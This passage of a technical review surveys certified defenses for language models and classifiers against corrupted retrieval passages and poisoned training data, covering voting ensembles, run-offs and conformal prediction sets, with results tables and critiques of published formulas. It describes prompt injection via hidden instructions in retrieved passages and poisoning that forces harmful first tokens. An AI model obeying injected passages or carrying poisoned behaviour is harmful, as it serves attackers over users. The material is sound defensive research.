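- If |η − r| < L ≤ η + r, the attacker may be able to force the fallback, but can't introduce any other token.
- If L ≤ η − r, no token can lead by more than η, so the fallback always comes next.
- Otherwise, the attacker may be able to choose the token, and certification fails.

For one corrupted passage, this gives:

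| Lead (L) | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Attacker may choose | Top token or fallback | Fallback |
| 2.5 | Top token | Top token | Fallback |
| 4.7 | Top token | Top token | Top token or fallback |

With a threshold of at least r, the attacker can therefore choose between at most two tokens at each step. The certification procedure follows every combination of these choices and reports the quality of the worst answer. Xiang and colleagues used thresholds of 1 and 4 for biographies, where many words are predictable from the sentence so far. They used 0 for short answers, where the fallback is less useful because the whole answer is only a few tokens long.

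Their other method generates a separate answer for each group and extracts its keywords. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers, then prompts the model to write a final answer from the rest. Each answer counts at most once towards a keyword, so the method is a vote in which each group can support several keywords.

The table below compares the two methods. Each cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the guaranteed score when one of the ten passages is corrupted. Another language model scored the quality of the biographies out of 100.

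| Model | Task | Keywords | Summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 71% / 38% | 62% / 37% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 61% / 26% | 62% / 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Biographies, η = 4 | 64.8 / 46.6 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | RealtimeQA | 64% / 34% | 61% / 31% |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 56% / 31% | 53% / 36% |
| Llama-2-7B | Biographies, η = 4 | 62.2 / 46.4 | 62.4 / 41.6 |

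Neither method is consistently better. Each question dataset had only 100 questions, so the differences in guaranteed accuracy correspond to one to five questions. The language models are also small and several generations old.

For biographies, a threshold of 1 gave better text when there was no attack, with scores of about 71 for both models. However, it sometimes left more than a thousand possible answers. In those cases, the researchers scored a random sample of 100 and took the worst score, which is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

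Results against real attacks were also mixed. When a passage contained hidden instructions, ordinary RAG with Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer to 66% of the RealtimeQA questions. Summing probabilities reduced this to 5% and the keyword method reduced it to 15%, but the keyword method answered more questions correctly (72% against 57%).

The experiments don't show whether, for each token, summing probabilities is better than counting one hard vote per passage. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used only majority voting, which certified 71% of answers with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B.

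### Votes for the next token

Targeted Partition Aggregation, from Ghitu and Wicker, defends against poisoned fine-tuning data. Each base model starts from the same pretrained language model and trains on its own part of the data. The models vote on the next token, and all of them continue from the winning token.

The usual certificate guarantees that the prediction won't change, but many changes to a text are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with nine votes for "Sorry", eight for "I", three for "You" and none for "Sure". One poisoned sample can put "I" ahead of "Sorry". But making the reply start with "Sure" takes at least six poisoned samples, because the attacker has to take votes from both "Sorry" and "I".

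In general, let v_t be the target's votes and v_c the votes for any other token c. The attacker needs at least the smallest r for which

Σ over c ≠ t of max(0, v_c − v_t − r) ≤ r

The left side counts the votes that the other tokens hold above the target's new total. The attacker has to remove all of them and can move only r votes. In the example, the left side is 4 + 3 = 7 for r = 5, which is over the limit, and 3 + 2 = 5 for r = 6, which is within it. The formula printed in the paper appears to give the target's final vote total, which equals r only if the target starts with no votes.

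Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 models, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. The median prediction could withstand almost 250 poisoned samples, the theoretical maximum and 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Base models for CIFAR-10 agree far less, probably because they don't share a pretrained model. However, a response took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3.

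The targeted certificate counts hard votes, but Ghitu and Wicker also tested a run-off with the ordinary certificate. They trained ensembles of 20 models on human preference data and measured the share of prompts with a certified first token:

| Model | Changes | Majority vote | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.21% | 96.33% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.54% | 62.01% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.23% | 90.62% |
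| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.60% | 42.41% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.41% | 94.79% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.54% | 53.86% |

These gains of 16 to 45 points are far larger than those for poisoned image datasets. They are hard to check because the paper doesn't say how it calculated the run-off certificate over the whole vocabulary. To certify nine changes, at least 19 of the 20 models must score the winner above any given other token. If every model votes for its highest-scoring token, no two models can then vote for the same losing token, which would be surprising for so many prompts. But the models generated text with some randomness, so they may not always have voted for their highest-scoring token. A final round based on logits would remove that noise.

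Holding a run-off is easy even with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, because each model compares only two logits. Certification also involves every other token, so 20 models need about a million comparisons per generated token. That is manageable for a defender who has all the logits, but not for one whose provider reveals only the top few. An FA ensemble would be much harder to certify, because there are about 1.25 billion pairs of rivals to check.

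A large vocabulary also gives the attacker more potential finalists. Most tokens rank far below the winner, but a near-synonym with no votes could outrank the winner in most of the models that didn't vote for the winner. If those models' votes are so scattered that the runner-up has only one, a single poisoned sample could put the synonym in the final. A targeted certificate for a run-off would need its own proof, because the target would only have to reach the final and beat one rival.

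### One attack on many test points

Certifying each test point separately allows a different attack on each one, so the certificates together can understate how many predictions would survive any single attack. Suppose three models classify three images, and each image gets two correct votes, from a different pair of models. Poisoning one model can reverse the prediction for any given image, so the certified fraction at one change is 0%. But each model votes correctly on only two of the images, so poisoning it leaves the third correctly classified.

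Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, uses a similar example and calculates such guarantees with an integer programme. The programme divides a fixed number of poisoned samples among the parts of the training data and finds the division that reverses the most predictions. An earlier version by other researchers covered only DPA, while Ooi's also covers FA and the run-off. For the run-off, it uses the certificate of Rezaei and colleagues to determine how many altered votes each prediction can withstand.

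This certified up to 14% more test samples than separate DPA certificates across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. But the guarantee is less specific, because it gives the number of predictions that survive an attack without identifying which ones.

Ghitu and Wicker applied the idea to batches of 100 prompts. It raised the share of first tokens certified under majority voting by up to nine percentage points. The improvement was much larger for targeted attacks. With nine changes, the share of Gemma2-2B prompts protected from a harmful first token rose from 26.19% to 95.50%.

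That increase looks too large. In the separate certificates, 34% of the Gemma2-2B prompts were not certified even against seven changes. Under the certificate's assumptions, an attacker who poisoned nine of the 20 parts at random would succeed on more than half of those prompts on average, which is over 17% of all prompts. At least one choice of nine parts must succeed on at least that many, so a valid certificate couldn't protect 95.50% of prompts.

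The optimisation problem printed in the paper may be the cause. It lets the attacker exploit only models that already vote for the target, which is the reverse of the accompanying explanation.

### Sets of possible classes

Some classifiers return a set of classes, such as cat and dog, that contains the right class with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction is one way to build these sets. The defender scores the correct class of each image in a separate calibration set and picks a threshold that, for example, about 90% of these scores reach. For a new image, the set includes every class that reaches the threshold. An attacker who poisons the training or calibration data can add classes to the set or remove them.

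This method needs a score for every class, but Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, build it from hard votes. They train k classifiers on separate parts of the data, as in DPA. If π_y is the share of classifiers that vote for class y, its score is

s(y) = e^(π_y) / Σ over all classes j of e^(π_j)

This is a softmax score computed from vote shares instead of logits. Counting votes limits the attacker's influence, because one change to the training data moves a class's share by at most 1/k. The certificate calculates how far r changes could move the scores and the threshold, then checks whether any class could enter or leave the set.

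Scholten and Günnemann added the exponential step because raw vote shares produced overly large sets, probably because many classes get no votes. If the correct class gets no votes on more than 10% of the calibration images, the threshold for raw shares falls to 0 and every set contains every class. With the exponential step and ten classes, a class with no votes scores 0.085 if the classifiers all agree, but 0.090 if they split evenly among the other nine. The threshold can therefore exclude that class when the classifiers agree and include it when they don't.

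On CIFAR-10 with 100 classifiers, the prediction sets contained the right class 90.7% of the time and had 3.18 classes on average. Over 34% of the sets were guaranteed to keep all their classes after four changes to the training data. On CIFAR-100, the average set had about 43 of the 100 classes, which is too many to be useful. Starting from pretrained classifiers reduced this to about 18.

Poisoned calibration data was easier to defend against. Scholten and Günnemann split the calibration data into 22 parts, used each part to build a set of classes, and kept the classes that appeared in enough of the sets. Over 93% of the combined sets were guaranteed to keep all their classes after four changes, and they averaged fewer than one class. This experiment assumed clean training data, so it could use one classifier's ordinary class probabilities.

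Average softmax scores might work better than vote shares when the training data is poisoned, because they can rank classes that get no votes. Like a vote share, a class's average score moves by at most 1/k when one change is made to the training data, so nearly the same certificate should apply. The paper doesn't test this. A run-off wouldn't be enough, because it compares only two classes and the prediction set needs a score for every class.
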